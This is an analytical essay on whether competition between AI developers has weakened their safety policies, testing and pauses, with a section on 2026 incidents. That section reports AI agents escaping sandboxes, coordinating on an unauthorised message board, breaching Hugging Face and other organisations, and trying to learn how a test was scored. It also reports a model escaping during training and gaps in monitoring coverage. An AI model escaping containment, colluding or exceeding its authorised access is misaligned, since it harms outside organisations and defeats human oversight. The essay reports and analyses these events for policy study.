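In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors to the policy it uses for models that could cause severe harm. The announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives the short version: if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". The policy itself, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, is stricter. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has done this, and may then lower its safeguards in that area only if:

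- it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it acknowledges the change publicly
- its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards achieve less once someone else has released a dangerous system. If a terrorist can get help with a weapon from a rival's model, refusing the same request on ChatGPT prevents little. This argument makes sense for misuse but not for loss of control, because a second system that nobody can stop is a new danger, whatever the first one does.

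Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks. OpenAI wrote the third condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". The condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safety standards, but if every company had such a clause, one careless developer could lead all the others to settle for standards just above its own. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any use of the clause.

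Anthropic dropped a more important promise on 24 February 2026. In its first safety policy, in 2023, it had committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It adds that this situation had "not yet arisen". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

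What Anthropic now promises for its most capable models depends on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead of everyone else | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
| All rivals with comparable models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary |
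| One rival adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Close races are the most dangerous kind in *Racing to the Precipice*, but none of these commitments requires a delay when rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still lists the appendix on competitors.

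In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave two reasons for the change that would have applied even to a company with no competitors. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, the main example, models passed the quick tests, and longer studies took so long that newer models were out before they finished. Second, some of the protections looked impossible for one company to provide. A RAND report had found that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

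Still, these policies are the best evidence that competition has weakened promises about safety, because the companies themselves cite it as a reason. Competition has also had the opposite effect. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of its first one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then take more interest in that practice. Competition for staff can improve only the practices that applicants know about. The blogger thezvi quotes Amodei's account approvingly in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes others to race too.

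### Reports of shorter testing

Companies were hurrying launches well before 2025. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, hoping to take customers from Google. Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations after the chatbot threatened some users. In May 2024 OpenAI announced its model GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful.

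In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to assess new models, when they had previously had several months. Its anonymous sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023, and one of the testers said that some dangerous capabilities did not appear until two months into the tests. The Decoder noted that OpenAI published its new safety framework shortly after such reports.

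OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. It says in the framework's announcement that progress in reasoning lets it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that automated tests can "keep up with this faster cadence". Experts still do slower "deep dives". This is a reasonable answer for a small update to a model the company has already examined, but it is less convincing for a new model, because an automated test finds only the problems its designers thought to look for. OpenAI also chooses how often to release models, and competition may be part of why it releases them so often.

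Less frequent testing can be just as careful. In October 2024 Anthropic changed its policy to require a full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements instead of three. It said the shorter period had forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

OpenAI appears to have moved in the other direction. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, the company says that models must pass a safety review before each new stage of development, and that its stricter requirements slow down releases. Like the claim about efficiency in 2025, this is the company's own account. An archive scored protein scientists' work, which made their haste measurable, but no such score exists for the thoroughness of AI testing. Companies also haven't published comparable figures for the hours they spend testing each model.

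### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from their sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored.

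On 20 September, another OpenAI model escaped during training and used a public chatbot. Between the earlier incident and this one, Fortune (2026) reported that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had failed to disclose it.

Anthropic had similar accidents. In July the company disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during hacking tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. It disclosed a fourth incident in September, Reuters reported.

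The companies' explanations are mostly technical. Anthropic attributed the three breaches to misconfigured tests. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI attributed the September escape to a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later.

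In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had left out a safeguard that would probably have helped. Before July it concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and didn't cover every run in which models used tools. When it later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, the system raised an alarm at the point in the recording about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

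OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A developer in a close race has an obvious reason to avoid that extra computing. But OpenAI doesn't say that it limited monitoring to keep up with rivals, and a company without rivals could also have misjudged which work was dangerous. NASA made that kind of mistake when it didn't classify the Apollo 1 test as hazardous.

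Competition could still have contributed to any of these accidents, for instance if overworked staff had no time to check a configuration. The companies' explanations don't cover underlying causes like that. More incidents don't necessarily mean that developers took fewer precautions, since models became much better at hacking in 2026 and a developer that runs more hacking tests gives its agents more chances to escape.

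### Whether the pauses came before or after harm

If competition always forced companies to keep going, none of them would have stopped in 2026. Both OpenAI and Anthropic did, several times:

| Month in 2026 | What the company held back | What preceded it |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic's release of its hacking model, Mythos | No known harm |
| July | OpenAI's use of frontier models for research that ran code or used tools with internet access | The Hugging Face attack |
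| August | Two weeks of OpenAI's training on models meant for release, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its coming model Astra was a dangerous hacker |
| August | Anthropic's external hacking tests, and for several weeks its riskier training | Its models' breaches of real organisations |
| September | OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models | The escape on 20 September |
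| September | OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Poor results in internal tests |
| November | Anthropic's next model, by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Most of OpenAI's pauses followed an accident, much as the United States and the Soviet Union stopped flying crews after Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1. These pauses show that a company will interrupt a race after an alarming failure, but they are weaker evidence of how careful it was beforehand.

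OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of precaution. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, and OpenAI shelved it before customers could use it. But the decision came after two months of bad publicity, so OpenAI may have been more cautious than it would have been in the spring.

Anthropic's November delay is the best candidate for a delay that came before any harm. The company delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company first wanted better alignment and better protection against theft. In the same passage, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that the leading American companies are rarely more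 than a few months apart. Anthropic therefore waited when its own policy no longer required it to. If its lead was three months, a six-week delay used up half of it.

Outsiders can't confirm that delay because, as the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training begins. The blogger still believes something moved, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. The pause left smaller research projects running, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But it also took people away from other work. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

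### What the pauses cost

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the September stop came "at a real competitive cost", but they gave no figure. Amodei said in October that holding back Mythos had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Both companies benefit from seeming to have made a sacrifice, so these claims need checking against what happened to their products.

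Anthropic's products don't seem to have suffered much. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of two other models in November. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway. If Anthropic loses customers by delaying its next model, this will show only in 2027.

OpenAI may have lost more, because it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while Claude Opus 5.5 was leading the Intelligence Index. But no one can know whether Astra would have regained the lead, or whether customers would have wanted an agent that exceeded its instructions.

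OpenAI may also have given up less than usual by pausing, because it was short of computing power. In early September so many people were using Astra that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Computers that aren't training a new model can often serve paying customers instead.

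Both companies therefore lost research time during the pauses, but nobody has shown that either lost its place in the market as a result. Semafor reported that earlier in the year the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. The pauses show that a company can do so for weeks, but they don't show whether it could do so for a year.

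### Calls for everyone to slow down

During these pauses, company leaders began asking for a general slowdown. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in September that no developer should keep expanding its models at top speed. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until the industry had common safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Altman told his staff he was considering a pause coordinated with rivals.

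In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on pace, and global cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Altman agreed with the essay and promised to do the same, and Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Admitting an outside evaluator is a larger commitment than endorsing a slowdown, because the company gives up some secrecy and control.

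Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed. According to ETV Bharat, he implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. A company can indeed delay a model without an agreement, but the delay is likely to be shorter when a rival could use the time to get ahead. Meta's absence would also make any agreement among the others harder to keep.

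By early December the companies still had no joint pause. In late September six technology companies had signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, but it was voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), therefore concentrated on principles for a federal law. One would make companies assess risks before training a model as well as before selling it, and another would require tests by the government or licensed independent bodies.

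Amodei also wants the law to stop companies from using a new frontier model to build its successor for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a waiting period on its own, but it lasts only 14 days and exempts alignment, security and safety work. The gap between 14 and 60 days is only a rough sign of how much precaution Amodei thinks competition prevents, because he calls the 14-day rule an experiment and might have started with a short period anyway.

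A few hours later Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, which would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They complained that they were making safety decisions without knowing whether other companies were meeting comparable standards. They prefer to base the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders can't check the scores OpenAI has published because it computes them with internal code.

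Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objects that Amodei's plan would slow AI development for far too short a time. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States isn't nearly that far ahead of China, so he wants an immediate pause followed by serious negotiations. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He thinks American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which probably limits how long a delay he would accept, even if every American company joined it.

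### Testing and oversight in the armed forces

The Pentagon has been reducing independent testing of weapons. Its operational test office, which Congress created in 1983, oversees trials under realistic combat conditions and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. In May 2025 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and give up its contractors. He said that the office duplicated other work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year and help get weapons to troops faster. The army, navy and air force still run their own trials, but fewer independent experts now check the results.

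The Pentagon also moved in 2025 to close offices it had set up to reduce civilian casualties. These changes affect every kind of weapon, and budget cuts explain them at least as well as rivalry with China does. The January 2026 memorandum is closer to direct evidence, because Hegseth justified waiving requirements in it by citing the need for speed in a race over military AI. But it isn't publicly known whether an unsafe system has entered service as a result, and failures in classified programmes may stay secret for decades.

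The fullest argument that urgency is lowering military standards is *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), by two researchers at the AI Now Institute, a group critical of the AI industry. The paper starts with Chauncey Starr, the nuclear industry veteran whom Ruttan quoted. Starr helped develop the idea of a risk threshold, the level of danger above which someone has to act. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, and a design target 10,000 times lower. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure such risks and the public and its representatives should decide how much to accept.

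Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and use talk of a race with China to justify accepting more. They also accuse the companies of borrowing engineering terms and loosening their meaning, as with "safety case", which to an engineer means a documented argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI introduced what it calls safety cases in 2026. Whether these meet the engineering standard depends on whether the company first defines the use and the acceptable level of risk.

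They think lower standards would also hurt the United States militarily, since unreliable or easily hacked AI would give its enemies an advantage.

The history Khlaaf and Myers West cite supports their argument less than it first seems to. Starr developed his thresholds during the nuclear arms race, so an arms race doesn't have to lower safety standards. They could reply that democratic institutions set the standards then, whereas companies are setting them now. However, Starr's figures were for civilian power stations. Military nuclear programmes of the period were often less careful, as the fire at Windscale shows, so a fair comparison would look at how armed forces tested their own systems. Khlaaf and Myers West make a good case that military AI needs explicit thresholds, but they don't measure whether testing weakened as rivalry increased.

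### What a causal test would need

To show that competition reduces precaution in AI, researchers would need a measure of precaution that is comparable across models. Testing time alone is not enough, because automation changes how much a tester can finish in a day. A better record would include the tests a company planned, the tests it completed, the serious problems it left unfixed and how many days it moved the release.

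The test also needs competitive pressure to change for reasons unrelated to the model's safety. A rival's surprise release, such as DeepSeek's reasoning model in January 2025, would work. Researchers could compare models that competed directly with it against models from the same companies that didn't, such as image generators. Suppose companies had planned eight weeks of tests for both groups, then cut this to five weeks for the direct competitors and seven for the others. The direct competitors would have lost two more weeks of testing than the others, which would be a fair estimate of the effect of competition if nothing else affected the two groups differently at the time.

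Nobody has published data like this for AI. The studies of airlines and car inspections could compare many companies, but only a handful train frontier models. Each company releases a few important models a year, each more capable than the last, so one unusual launch could change the result of a similar study.

With so few cases, judging how competition has affected AI safety would depend largely on internal documents. Congressional investigators used such documents to connect Boeing's safety decisions to its contest with Airbus. For AI, the public has anonymous accounts of rushed testing and the companies' own explanations of their accidents. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators, who could begin collecting better evidence by recording each test plan before a launch date is set and the reason for every later change.
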